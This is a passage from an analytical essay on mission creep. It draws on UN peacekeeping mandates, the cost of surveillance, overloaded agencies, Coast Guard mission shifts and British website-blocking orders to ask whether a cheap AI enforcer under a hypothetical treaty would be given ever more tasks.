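Hultman and her co-authors think that non-democracies benefit more from taking part, whether or not the mission succeeds. UN payments can help support their armies, their soldiers gain training and experience, and their governments may attract less criticism for abuses at home. Long, complex missions provide more of these benefits. When the Council gave the Congo mission a much more complex mandate in 2004, Pakistan increased its contribution from 1,135 troops to 3,570. Democratic leaders have more reason to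 worry that voters will turn against a long deployment abroad.

The study is observational, and complex missions may differ from simple ones in ways the model does not capture. The number of tasks is also a rough measure of difficulty. Still, the same relationship held among missions in the same year, so a general rise in both mandates and non-democratic contributions does not easily explain it.

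The countries that write ambitious mandates often don't supply the soldiers who carry them out. A diplomat who adds a task to protect refugees does not have to find the battalion that will do it. More than half of the missions since 1991 went to countries where violence was still going on, so the battalion may face serious danger. The UN compensates the governments that send troops, but all its members share the expense, so any one country pays only part of it.

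This arrangement helps to explain why the Council kept adding tasks although they were expensive. A high total cost restrains principals only to the extent that they bear it themselves. When Oksamytna and Lundgren were writing, the United States paid about 28% of the cost of peacekeeping and France paid less than 6%. As a drafter, the United States was more likely than France to drop tasks that the Secretariat had proposed, and less likely to add its own. Two countries are too few to establish that their shares of the cost were the reason, but the difference is what one would expect if principals became more careful as their own share rose.

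With an AI enforcer, too, the people who assign the work could be different from those who bear the burden. Its principals might pay for the computers while other people put up with the searches and mistaken accusations. A low price for the principals would then be weak evidence that a task's total burden is small.

### Mandates that shrank

Guterres's appeal had little immediate effect on how the Council writes mandates. By the end of 2018, 151 countries had endorsed a general declaration on improving peacekeeping. But when Côte d'Ivoire and the Netherlands circulated a draft resolution on the mandating process, some permanent members were reluctant to accept collective rules, and the draft stalled. In March 2025, seven years after the appeal, the Council again debated Christmas tree mandates, and the United Nations summarised the debate as a choice between add-ons and core tasks.

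In 2026 the Council did begin to cut tasks, most clearly in Colombia. In 2017 it had set up a mission of unarmed observers to verify two parts of the peace agreement between the government and the FARC rebels: the return of former fighters to civilian life and guarantees of their security. The Council later told the mission to monitor rural reform and the agreement's provisions on ethnic groups as well. On 30 October 2026 it removed both additions and kept only the original tasks, according to Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission in Colombia* (2026). The vote was 15 to 0 (Martínez, *UN Votes 15 to 0 to Narrow Colombia Mission*, 2026).

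In this case, a single body went through the full cycle of mission creep, including its reversal. Principals can take tasks back, and can even agree unanimously to do so. But monitoring land reform is very different from enforcement, and the added tasks had lasted for years before the principals removed them.

The Council's changes in South Sudan, the site of the 209 tasks, are less clear. In April 2026 the United States drafted a renewal that lowered the limit on troops. bne IntelliNews' *UN Security Council extends South Sudan peacekeeping mission* (2026) reports that the mission kept its core work of protecting civilians, monitoring human rights and supporting the political transition. Britain called the new mandate "credible, deliverable" in its Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office statement. China and Russia abstained, and CGTN Africa's *UN keeps South Sudan mission in place,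 scales back deployment* (2026) reports that they objected to the cut in troops. With fewer soldiers and the same core duties, the mission could become more overloaded.

Money probably had much to do with the change of direction. The National's *global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026) reports that UN peacekeeping was $2 billion short when its budget year began in July 2025, more than a third of what it had expected to raise. Donors had paid late or not in full. The United States has also argued that missions should finish their work and close (Radio Tamazuj, *U.S. says UN peacekeeping missions must adapt or close*), and it successfully pressed for the mission in Lebanon to end in December 2026. The shortage and the American campaign happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much narrowing either would have caused alone.

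In November 2026 the Council cut the limit on soldiers in the Central African Republic by 2,046, to 12,000, and the limit on police by about a quarter. Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026) adds that the mission is to keep working towards gradually transferring selected tasks to the country's own authorities. Those tasks will move from the peacekeepers to another existing body.

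## Whether cost holds principals back from assigning tasks

According to Premise 2, the cost of a new task restrains principals when the enforcing body is human. Cost could stop them from assigning the task, or it could limit how much of the task the body does after they assign it. The South Sudan peacekeepers' 209 tasks suggest that the second is common. The difference matters for an AI enforcer because removing the cost would have different effects in the two cases.

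### Expense as an unwritten limit

The idea that cost can prevent an activity altogether is familiar in privacy law. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) argues that the expense of an activity can protect people much as a law would. A fence, for example, deters people because climbing it takes effort, whereas a law deters them by threatening penalties. Surden adds "latent structural constraints", which are costs that nobody designed and that follow from the state of technology.

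One of his examples is court records, which are public and sometimes contain social security numbers and financial details. When the records were on paper, anyone who wanted those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search through thousands of pages. Few people would do this routinely, so there was little need for a law against it. The effort required had protected the information, and that protection weakened once courts put searchable records online, although no legislature had voted for the change.

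Policymakers easily overlook the protection that high cost provides, because they seldom ask why an unwanted thing is not happening. This protection also tends to fail abruptly, because a new technology can remove a cost that had stopped nearly everyone. The drafters of the invented AI treaty, for example, might not bother to forbid the enforcer from doing tax work, because no arms inspectorate they had known could have afforded to do any.

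Surden's essay contains no measurements, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) put prices on one of these protections in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that long surveillance had once been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", but he gave no figures.

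Bankston and Soltani estimated that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour in pay and benefits. Following someone secretly takes about five agents, who surround the target so that one of them always has a clear path to follow.

| Method | Agents on duty | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit on foot | 5 | $168,000 | $250 |
| Secret pursuit by car | 5 | $184,800 | $275 |
| Radio beeper, followed by car | 2 | $70,760 | $105 |
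| GPS device | none once installed | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company | none | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The $240 for GPS consists of a $40 subscription and four hours of agents' time to fit and remove the device. Pursuit by car costs 770 times as much. The estimates leave out the price of equipment and the time agents spend studying the results. If an agent spent two hours a day on the GPS data, the bill would rise to $3,040, most of it for that time. Pursuit by car would still cost about 60 times as much.

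Bankston and Soltani also give one figure for how much the FBI used the cheap method. After the ruling, the FBI said it had to get warrants for 3,000 GPS devices then in use or switch them off. Following 3,000 people in person would take 15,000 agents even if they never slept, and the FBI had only 13,785. At the FBI's average working week of 50 hours, the whole force could have followed about 820 people around the clock. The FBI therefore could not have done most of this tracking by having agents follow people, at least not continuously.

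This does not show how quickly use rises as cost falls, because there is no comparable count of the people agents followed before GPS. Some demand also remained when the cost returned to its old level. Bankston and Soltani cite a news report that teams of six to eight agents replaced GPS tracking in many cases after the ruling.

A more serious problem for premise 2 is that both examples are mainly about how much of a permitted activity takes place, not about new tasks. The FBI already had the job of investigating suspects, and GPS let it do more of that. Similarly, people had always been allowed to read court files.

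Bankston and Soltani's evidence that cost affects assignment is limited to extreme cases. They quote Judge Richard Posner, who compared mass GPS tracking to hiring another 10 million police officers to tail every vehicle on the road. No legislature would order that from a human police force, so the question of whether to order it comes up only if the price falls far enough.

### Agencies that did not want the work

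An agency may also resist a task because of burdens that do not appear in its budget. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about size, and are wary of work that would distract from their central job or make them enemies. One of his examples is the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, which avoided narcotics cases for many years and was slow to take on organised crime. Hoover feared that drug work would expose his agents to bribery. The FBI gained authority over drug cases only in 1982, almost ten years after his death.

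Cases like these are better evidence than GPS tracking that a burden can block an assignment. But Hoover wanted to protect the bureau's reputation rather than its payroll, and a cheaper way to investigate drug dealers would not have removed the danger of bribes. The objection also came from the agency, not from its principals. An AI enforcer might not raise such an objection unless its developers had trained it to decline some tasks.

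### Duties without staff

Research on European governments gives more support to the view that cost limits performance. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, study what happens when legislatures keep adding policies for the same agencies to carry out. They use "policy triage" to describe how an overloaded agency favours some duties and delays or neglects others.

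They attribute the overload to politicians' incentives. A new policy shows voters that a politician has responded to a problem. Paying for more inspectors earns little credit, because voters can rarely trace better inspections to a particular politician. If the policy fails, the politician can often blame the agency or another level of government.

*Conclusion* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025), the last chapter of the same book, compares Denmark, Germany, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Italy and Portugal. Between 1976 and 2020, the average number of environmental policies in these countries grew by 662%, and the average number of social policies by 28.3%. Resources for implementing them stagnated at best and often declined. The growth figures are based on counts of policies, not hours of work, so the workload may have grown by much less than 662%, but it still seems to have grown faster than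 the resources.

When a duty arrives without money, nobody gets the chance to object to it in a budget meeting.

To discourage new rules, eighteen democracies have adopted schemes in which each new rule must replace an old one. Knill and his co-authors doubt that these work well, because ministries usually police their own compliance, and some American agencies responded by putting more provisions into each rule.

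Danish politicians rarely add a policy without adding resources, and the Danish environmental agency has a procedure for checking whether a proposed rule is feasible before the government adopts it. An appendix to the book, *Overview of the Empirical Evidence* (2026), rates 38 public bodies for how much triage they practise. Twelve have low levels, 14 medium and 12 high. Seven of the eight Danish bodies have low levels, and all six Portuguese bodies have high levels.

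The same appendix rates how hard it is for politicians to shift blame onto each body. Blame is hard to shift onto all 12 bodies with little triage and easy to shift onto all 12 with a lot. The researchers rated both things themselves, so the close match may partly reflect their judgement. But it fits the idea that politicians take account of a task's cost when they will have to answer for the results. It is less clear whether they then assign fewer tasks or assign just as many and pay for them.

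### Inspections that stopped

Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, tested how one new duty affected an agency's older ones. The US Acid Rain Program limited pollution from power plants. Its first phase, from 1995, covered mainly the largest and dirtiest plants, which were in six of the ten regions of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The other four regions had to join in 2000. For about five years, only some regional offices had the extra work, while staff numbers changed similarly in both groups.

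The researchers tracked EPA inspections at 4,338 industrial sites from 1990 to 2001, leaving out inspections that were only about acid rain. Before 1995, the chance of an inspection followed similar trends in both groups of regions. By the third year of the programme, it had fallen by about 22.6% in the regions with the extra work, compared with the others. The difference disappeared once all regions had to run the programme.

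Kaplaner and his co-authors checked several other explanations. State and local inspectors did not make up for the missing visits. The result also held without plants under several programmes, where new monitoring equipment might have made visits unnecessary. The EPA did slightly more checking from its offices, but not enough to compensate for the fall in site visits, which take more time. The result is fairly robust, but a hidden difference between the regions about as large as the biggest one before 1995 would make the second-year effect statistically insignificant.

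The published version, *Administrative Overload and Policy Triage* (2025), adds 28 interviews with officials in Germany, Italy and Portugal. In the working paper, one Italian official said that requests from the European Union come first, then those from the ministry and the provinces, and "all the other things are after, after everything, when there is time".

In the acid rain case, the cost of the new task did not stop Congress from assigning it, and other duties lost resources as a result. But all this research starts with tasks that principals did assign. It leaves out proposals that a minister dropped because the agency would have needed 300 more inspectors, and such cases would support premise 2. Overloaded agencies show that cost does not always stop principals from assigning tasks, but it may still stop them often.

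### The Coast Guard after September 2001

The US Coast Guard is a closer parallel to an AI enforcer, because it can compel people to comply and uses the same boats and aircraft for many purposes. It has eleven missions by law, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012). They include port security, stopping drug smuggling and illegal migration, enforcing fishing rules, search and rescue, and maintaining buoys and lights.

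After the attacks of 11 September 2001, guarding ports became urgent. The Coast Guard was the obvious body to do it, but it had to take boats from other missions. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Coast Guard* (2002) that patrol boats which had chased drug smugglers were still guarding harbours more than a year later. GAO also compared the hours that boats, ships and aircraft spent on each mission before the attacks with the hours they spent in the 2003 fiscal year. Hours on port security grew the most, and hours on the other missions changed as follows.

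| Mission | Change in hours |
|---|---|
| Defence readiness | +518% |
| Stopping illegal migration | +81% |
| Ice operations | +44% |
| Buoys and other aids to navigation | −2% |
| Enforcement against foreign fishing boats | −16% |
| Search and rescue | −22% |
| Protecting fish stocks and other marine life | −26% |
| Stopping illegal drugs | −44% |

Congress had worried about this. DHS OIG's *FY 2003 Mission Performance United States Coast Guard* explains that the Homeland Security Act of 2002 restricted the new department from reducing the Coast Guard's missions or its ability to perform them. The act also required an annual review of the missions unrelated to homeland security. The law could keep every mission in the mandate, but a boat assigned to one mission was still unavailable for others.

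The shift lasted through 2009, when the Coast Guard spent more time on homeland security than on its other missions for the eighth year in a row and the gap widened from 10% to 12% in a year, according to Defense Daily's *IG*. This comparison doesn't capture the whole shift, because the homeland security group includes drug interdiction, which had lost the largest share of its hours.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The inspector general's office did not verify the data behind the hours it reviewed in its *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2009)* (2010). Hill objects in *Giving More Than 100%*, a post on a specialist blog, that the totals count an hour the same whether it is spent in a small harbour boat, an ocean-going cutter or an aircraft. A drop in hours may also have causes other than the new work. Search and rescue, for example,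 takes less time in a year when fewer people need help. The Coast Guard's budget also grew after 2001, so the government did not expect it to do all the new work with its old resources.

Still, later reports describe similar trade-offs. Fisheries enforcement received only 4% of mission hours in 2023–24, according to The Maritime Executive's *Audit*. Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026) reports another shift between missions, and that the Coast Guard had lowered some targets to make them easier to meet. A principal who looked only at the list of missions, or at whether the service met its targets, could miss much of the decline.

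### More tasks, or the same tasks done in full

Suppose a legislature has given a human agency 20 tasks of equal size, but the agency has enough staff for only half the work, so it does the equivalent of 10 tasks. The legislature then replaces the agency with an AI enforcer that can do any number of tasks at almost no added cost.

Suppose principals have assigned 20 tasks, but cost has kept all but 10 from being done, and an AI then removes that limit. If cost had limited only how many assigned tasks were done, the mandate stays at 20 and enforcement doubles. If cost had also kept principals from assigning another 20 tasks, the mandate grows to 40 and enforcement quadruples. Only the second case is mission creep. Someone who measured only enforcement would see a large increase in both cases, and might wrongly conclude in the first that the principals had asked for more.

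Even if an AI enforcer took on only the tasks already in its mandate, it could still shock the people who live under the rules. Legislators often add duties that they don't expect anyone to carry out completely, and an AI enforcer might carry out every one. A strict procedure for adding tasks would not help, because these tasks would already be in the mandate. The principals would have to remove the ones they never meant to enforce in full, preferably before they switched the enforcer on.

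Which case is more likely seems to depend on who bears the cost, as in peacekeeping. A cheaper enforcer would change little for a legislature that already lets its agencies absorb new duties. Principals who pay for each task, or who must answer when it fails, would probably assign more tasks to a cheaper one. The states behind the treaty enforcer might well be in that position. Both kinds of principal could also assign tasks like Posner's, which no human force could attempt.

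An enforcer that performs every task could also change what principals assign next. They might grow more careful because each careless addition would have real consequences, or bolder because the enforcer would carry out every task. Huber and McCarty's model of capable agencies suggests they would grow bolder, but the politicians in it don't face voters angry about full enforcement.

Even when an AI does part of a job cheaply, the rest may not get done. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a trial in which a model flagged fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following them up. The treaty enforcer would not have to wait for a department, because it can cut a data centre's power itself.

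## British website blocking: an automated enforcer given new tasks

Britain's large internet providers run a much simpler automated enforcer than the one in the treaty example: software that stops customers from reaching websites on a list. BT introduced its software to block images of child sexual abuse, and within about ten years courts had ordered BT and its competitors to also block sites offering pirated films and counterfeit watches. Judges had to decide whether the extra work cost too much and who should pay for it, so this example shows in some detail how principals reason about a task that an existing system can do cheaply.

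### From child abuse images to film piracy

BT launched its blocking system, Cleanfeed, in 2004. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tries to keep images of child sexual abuse off the internet, supplies a list of web addresses and updates it twice a day. Cleanfeed first checks whether the server a customer wants to reach hosts anything on the list. If it does, a second stage stops the request only if the exact web address is listed. Cleanfeed can therefore block one site without blocking others on the same server. When he compared the providers' costs in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*, Arnold (2014) noted that the process needs very little human work.

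McIntyre (2011) writes in *Newzbin2* that the risk of copyright owners wanting to use Cleanfeed was already obvious in 2004. A BT director said at the time that if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great, BT would "simply cancel the project". He also thought copyright owners would probably sue someone else.

In 2011 six film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that gave access to pirated films. The studios had already won a case against the company behind an almost identical site, but Newzbin2 then appeared at the same address, apparently run from abroad by unknown people. Under section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the court can issue an order against an internet provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright, even if the provider has done nothing wrong. The studios regarded the application as a test case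 and planned to seek similar orders against the other large providers, according to SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011). McIntyre quotes a film industry representative as saying the studios chose BT because it was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place".

Mr Justice Arnold granted the order in July 2011. He described what the studios wanted as "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that this was feasible and did not suggest that the cost was excessive. McIntyre points out that Cleanfeed also deprived BT of two possible defences: that blocking had no clear legal basis, and that BT could not tell what it had to do. The existing system therefore made the new task both cheaper and easier to justify. According to the computer-security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Arnold also agreed that the order would be justified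 even if it kept only a minority of users away from Newzbin2.

The final order followed in October. SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reproduces its terms, which gave BT 14 days to comply and allowed it to do so by using Cleanfeed. The studios could add new addresses for Newzbin2 by notifying BT in writing. BT could temporarily suspend Cleanfeed without breaching the order if the studios consented in writing, whereas in 2004 it had counted on being free to cancel the system.

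BT also had to pay for the blocking. It expected to spend about £5,000 at the start and £100 on each later notification (MarkJ, 2011, *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy*). Cleanfeed had cost a six-figure sum to buy and as much again in renewals and upgrades, so the expected cost of the first block was at most 5% of the original purchase price.

### From films to watches

In 2014 the luxury group Richemont asked for orders requiring the five largest providers, BT, Sky, EE, TalkTalk and Virgin, to block six websites that sold counterfeit Cartier, Montblanc and IWC goods. Trade mark law had no equivalent of section 97A, so Arnold relied on the High Court's general power to grant an injunction whenever it is "just and convenient", which he interpreted in light of a European directive.

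In 2010, Parliament had passed a law providing for a purpose-built copyright blocking scheme. On 3 August 2011, six days after the Newzbin2 judgment, the government announced that it would not bring the scheme into force. The communications regulator had already criticised the scheme, so the judgment may not have been the reason. Still, blocking grew through powers the courts already had, much as states tend to use existing institutions before creating new ones.

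The providers did not want the extra work. Kitchin (2016) recounts in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* that they insisted they were neutral about Richemont's application, but that Arnold called their stance "all-out opposition" and pointed out that they had spent more than £620,000 on it. This is demand-driven creep, since the new tasks clearly came from outside and the providers' objections failed to stop them. An outside origin is harder to establish for the International Monetary Fund and UN peacekeeping.

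The providers did not seriously dispute that a single block was cheap, but they asked the court to consider the total cost of all the blocks that might follow. Arnold accepted that he could not judge one order in isolation. He was worried because Richemont had already confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites and nothing seemed to distinguish the six it had chosen, the most popular of which ranked below five-millionth in the world. He nevertheless granted the orders, "after some hesitation", and added a clause under which they would expire, provisionally after two years, unless the providers agreed to continue or the court extended them. A principal can therefore consider the many tasks likely to follow and still approve the next one.

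The cost of applying for blocks limited the number of requests more than the cost of blocking did. An unopposed copyright application cost the rights-holder about £14,000 per website, nearly three times what BT had expected to spend on blocking Newzbin2. Monitoring where the site had moved cost another £3,600 a year. At £14,000 per site, applications to block all 46,000 sites would have cost Richemont £644 million. Applying for many sites at once would presumably have cost less, but still a lot.

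Blocking took more labour than the 2011 estimate suggests. By 2014 BT was spending about 72 working days a year on copyright orders. A new order took 21 hours of staff time, including eight hours from lawyers, and an update took 14 hours. At the estimated £100 per update, BT would have been paying its lawyers and engineers about £7 an hour, so the estimate was too low unless each update combined several notifications.

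Internet providers also blocked some sites by mistake. In August 2013 BT and Virgin blocked the website of the *Radio Times*, a television listings magazine, for four days, apparently because the Premier League had sent them a wrong address. That December, Sky blocked the image-sharing site Imgur while trying to block a piracy site.

### The five heads of cost

Arnold had made the providers pay for carrying out the orders, and the Court of Appeal agreed by two votes to one. BT and EE appealed on this point and on the legal costs of the case. Sumption (2018), in *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another*, divided the cost of blocking into five categories. The Supreme Court unanimously made Richemont pay the last three, but left BT and EE to pay the legal costs.

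| Head of cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Buying and upgrading the hardware and software | Provider |
| Managing the system, including customer service | Provider |
| Processing a new order and setting up the block | Rights-holder |
| Updating the block when the website moves | Rights-holder |
| Costs and liabilities when blocking goes wrong through no fault of the provider | Rights-holder |

Sumption observed that most if not all of the costs in the first two rows "would be incurred in any event", because the providers needed blocking systems for child abuse images and parental controls. His division closely matches the formulas for incremental and stand-alone cost. Let F be the cost of buying and managing the system, *a* the cost of handling the child abuse list, and *b* everything that the court orders add. Then:

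- a system for child abuse images alone costs C(A) = F + a
- a separate system for court orders costs C(B) = F + b
- one system for both costs C(A,B) = F + a + b

The incremental cost of the court orders is *b*, and their stand-alone cost is *F* + *b*. Using one system for both tasks saves *F*, and this saving is called economies of scope.

BT's £5,000 was the price of one block, so it shouldn't be treated as the incremental cost, which covers the whole task. Suppose that F is £400,000 and that a provider receives 17 orders, each followed by 50 notifications. At BT's estimated prices, each order costs £10,000 and the whole task costs £170,000. This is much less than the £570,000 that a separate system would cost, but far from zero.

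F is also a saving only if one system can do both jobs, and often the providers preferred not to use one. Sky already had a system for the child abuse list, but in 2011 it spent a six-figure sum on a second system that it used only for copyright orders. For Sky, the incremental cost of the copyright task was therefore at least six figures. TalkTalk handled the orders with equipment it had bought for parental controls. Only BT and Virgin used their child abuse systems, and in 2012 BT added a second system, Nominum, which cost a seven-figure sum and also runs its parental controls. (The law firm Wiggin, in Wiggin's *Cartier v BT*, gives the seven-figure sum as the price of BT's original system, but in Arnold's account it belongs to Nominum.)

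### What charging the requester can restrain

The judges disagreed about who should pay mainly because they disagreed about what was fair. Arnold argued that providers profit from services that pirates use, so blocking is a normal cost of their business. He added that they could pass the cost on to their subscribers, as governments pay for the police out of general taxation. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Jackson said the cost was part of the price providers pay for their legal immunities.

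Sumption rejected both arguments because the providers had done nothing unlawful and only the rights-holder benefits from a block. English courts had long required innocent third parties, such as banks holding the proceeds of fraud, to help the victim, with the victim paying the costs. He saw no reason to treat website blocking differently.

The choice also affects incentives. Under Arnold's rule, the company requesting a block paid none of the cost of carrying it out, which was spread over the providers or millions of subscribers. UN peacekeeping has a similar problem, because the countries that write the mandates pay only part of the cost. Sumption's rule makes the requester pay, so a rights-holder has no reason to request a block that costs more to carry out than it is worth to them.

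But the rights-holder pays only for what its order adds, and the provider still pays F. Baseman criticised the same kind of pricing rule in regulated industries. Such a charge corrects for waste but leaves the existing system's advantage in place. If better software made *b* almost zero, the charge would be almost zero too, and it would stop helping principals keep a mandate narrow just when they needed it.

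Charging each requester a share of F would discourage more requests. The providers asked for this in the Court of Appeal but dropped the claim before the Supreme Court heard the case. Kitchin records that Lord Justice Briggs, whose dissent the Supreme Court largely followed, thought requesters should pay for their own orders but found it "virtually impossible" to divide the capital cost among them. Nobody knows how many orders a system will carry out until it is about to be replaced. If F is £400,000, an equal share is £40,000 with ten orders and £400 with a thousand. Each requester's share shrinks as principals add tasks, so even this charge would become less of a deterrent over time.

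Charging for mistakes may be more useful, because their cost does not disappear when software becomes cheap. The fifth head covers some of that cost by letting the provider pass on the costs and liabilities that result when a rights-holder sends a wrong address. But this protects the provider and does little for someone who only finds that a website no longer loads.

### Whether demand followed the price

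In June 2018 Sumption counted 17 further copyright orders since the Newzbin2 case. He thought that the use of blocking orders "seems likely to increase", although the film and music industries had stopped making regular requests in about 2016, according to TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Site Blocking Requests Have Stopped, For Now*. The Premier League continued to obtain orders against illegal streams of football matches, and the older orders stayed in force.

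The ruling on costs came about two years too late to explain the pause. The film and music companies stopped asking for new blocks while they were still paying nothing towards carrying them out.

There was some evidence that blocking worked. Arnold cited an analysis of traffic to 100 sites that linked to pirated video, covering January 2013 to May 2014. British traffic to the blocked sites fell by 71%, while traffic from the rest of the world rose by 28%. Many users moved to other pirate sites, but total British traffic to the 100 sites rose by only 11%, compared with 51% from the rest of the world.

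The film and music trade bodies gave TorrentFreak no concrete reason for the pause. The BPI, the music body, said it had already obtained orders against many of the major pirate brands and that other methods had since worked well. TorrentFreak suggested that the expense of applying may have been part of the reason. Either explanation would limit demand for a task that costs nothing to carry out, because requesters can run out of targets worth the trouble, or getting permission can cost more than the work itself.

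After the ruling, the studios could expect to pay more. Sumption stated his principle for website-blocking orders in general, but the case concerned trade marks, and Briggs had thought that copyright might be different. The studios still returned, obtaining new orders in July 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and February 2024. One pause and one return are not enough to measure how demand responds to price, but they suggest that the charge for carrying out a block was too small to matter much.

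The new orders were "dynamic", so rights-holders can add domains without going back to court. The Newzbin2 order had already let the studios add addresses for one site, but the dynamic orders have expanded much further. The four orders originally listed only about 50 domains. By August 2025 they probably covered more than 1,000, and perhaps twice as many, according to TorrentFreak's *New Cloudflare Pirate Site Blocking May Already Involve Thousands of Domains*. At 1,000 domains, the average is 250 per order. Rights-holders therefore needed far fewer court decisions per domain, which may explain the return better than any change in the cost of blocking.

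In July 2025 Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites and delivers their content from servers near the user, also began enforcing the orders by blocking pirate sites in Britain. It started with nearly 200 domains, according to ISPreview's *Cloudflare Blocking Access to Internet Piracy Websites in the UK* (2025). Its blocks also affect customers of small internet providers, which rights-holders had mostly left alone, and some people who use a virtual private network (VPN) to get around their provider's blocks.

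None of the four original orders mentions Cloudflare. Its notices refer to a High Court order of 8 August 2025, but TorrentFreak found no public document showing whether the court had ordered Cloudflare to block sites or the company had agreed to do so. Cloudflare might have to pay its own costs, because Sumption's reasoning depended on providers merely carrying traffic, and he warned that companies that store content, even temporarily, might be treated differently.

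### Faster blocking in Italy

Britain still had its blocking arrangements in 2026, when *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) compared European systems for the think tank CEPS. Nord Security, which requested and supported the study, sells a VPN that customers can use to get around website blocks, and courts and regulators have recently begun to make VPN companies block sites too. The study's judgements about the harm from blocking therefore need some caution, though its descriptions of how the systems work are less open to bias.

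Italy's Piracy Shield is designed for live sport, which loses most of its value when the match ends. Rights-holders report illegal streams as they appear, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. A judge cannot review a particular block beforehand. There is no equivalent at this stage of the £14,000 application and weeks of waiting that limited British requests.

Marcus and colleagues argue that this speed makes errors more likely, and that live blocking has caused more documented damage to innocent sites than any other method. Part of the problem is that many unrelated websites can share one IP address, and large content delivery networks reassign addresses so often that one may belong to a different site within minutes. Blocking an address can therefore stop the wrong site after the pirate site has moved.

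Marcus and his co-authors also warn that an order can grow far beyond what the court intended once rights-holders can add to the list themselves. Across Europe, the duty to block has spread from internet providers to companies that look up web addresses, delivery networks such as Cloudflare and, most recently, VPNs. They blame this partly on the fact that rights-holders pay none of the cost, and recommend that rights-holders contribute to the cost of blocking and pay for the damage when they ask for the wrong thing to be blocked. Britain has had part of that rule since 2018, but its lists have still grown.

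### How far the British case resembles an AI enforcer

The case is good evidence that an existing system can take on a similar task cheaply, and that principals notice this. The studios chose BT partly because of Cleanfeed, and the judge cited the system when he granted the order. The case is weaker evidence that low cost caused the extension. The European directive behind section 97A dates from 2001, three years before Cleanfeed, and Sky built a separate system for copyright orders. Sky's operating costs were more than £6 billion a year, so a court might well have decided that Sky and BT could afford to build blocking systems from scratch.

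Blocking also spread under closer supervision than the argument for creep assumes. A judge had to approve each order, although dynamic orders later gave judges less control over what was blocked. In ten years, blocking expanded from child abuse images to copyright and trade marks, a modest change for a system that could technically block anything on the web.

Cleanfeed could only compare addresses with a list. It could not tell whether a watch was counterfeit or a film pirated. People had to find the sites, make test purchases, prepare the evidence and keep track of addresses, and this work accounted for much of what rights-holders paid. A general-purpose AI could do most of it. The cost of applying for a blocking order would then fall along with the cost of blocking, leaving the judge's time as the main expense.

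## What an additional task would cost an AI enforcer

Even if a general-purpose AI took over most of the staff work behind website blocking, a new task could still be expensive in other ways. Whether its incremental cost would be close to zero, as the first half of premise 3 claims, depends on seven kinds of cost:

- specifying the task, which includes getting the principals to agree on what it covers
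- computation
- access to data, including any new sensors
- assurance, or checking that the enforcer does the task correctly and within its limits
- human review of individual decisions
- mistakes, whoever suffers from them
- interference, when the new task makes the enforcer worse at its existing ones

### The four requests to the treaty enforcer

These costs would vary widely across the four tasks that other agencies wanted the treaty enforcer to take on. A rough estimate looks like this:

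| Cost | Smuggled chips | Computing tax | Criminal hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | near zero | low | high | high |
| Computation | near zero | near zero | medium | low |
| Data access | low | near zero | near zero | high |
| Assurance | low | low | high | high |
| Human review | low | medium | high | medium |
| Mistakes | low | low | high | high |
| Interference | near zero | medium | medium | medium |

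The search for smuggled chips is the only task whose downsides are all minor. If the enforcer is wrong, customs officers just open a crate unnecessarily. Mistakes in the tax would do almost as little harm, since finance ministries can compare the enforcer's figures with electricity bills and refund anyone they overcharge. But operators who pay tax on their meter readings have a reason to tamper with the meters, which the enforcer also needs for arms control.

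Policing hacking requires no new data, but states disagree about which hacking is criminal, especially when their own spies do it. Cutting the power to the wrong customer could also take a hospital's records offline. Searching for biological weapons requires sensors in laboratories, where legitimate vaccine research can look much like weapons research.

An AI can draft rules in seconds, but states would still have to agree to them. Under the proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the major powers would bargain over the AI's duties, and might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to win China's support. To settle later disputes about what the duties mean, the AI could simulate a panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach. Specifying the duties would then take much less work, but the enforcer would be interpreting its own mandate.

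Some duties also require a physical presence. The night watchman is supposed to stop premature claims to space, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that help from a neighbouring galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Whoever polices distant space therefore has to be there already, however cheap computing becomes.

### New tasks from written instructions

Engineers once had to build or retrain a program for each new task. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes how that changed. Researchers took a language model and trained it further on more than 60 tasks, each described in ordinary language. The resulting model, FLAN, did better than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds not included in that training.

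Today an operator can give a model a new job by adding text to its input that states the goal, the rules, and the databases and commands the model may use. The model's parameters stay the same, so one system can check tax figures in one request and look for stolen chips in the next. The operator can end the task by deleting the text.

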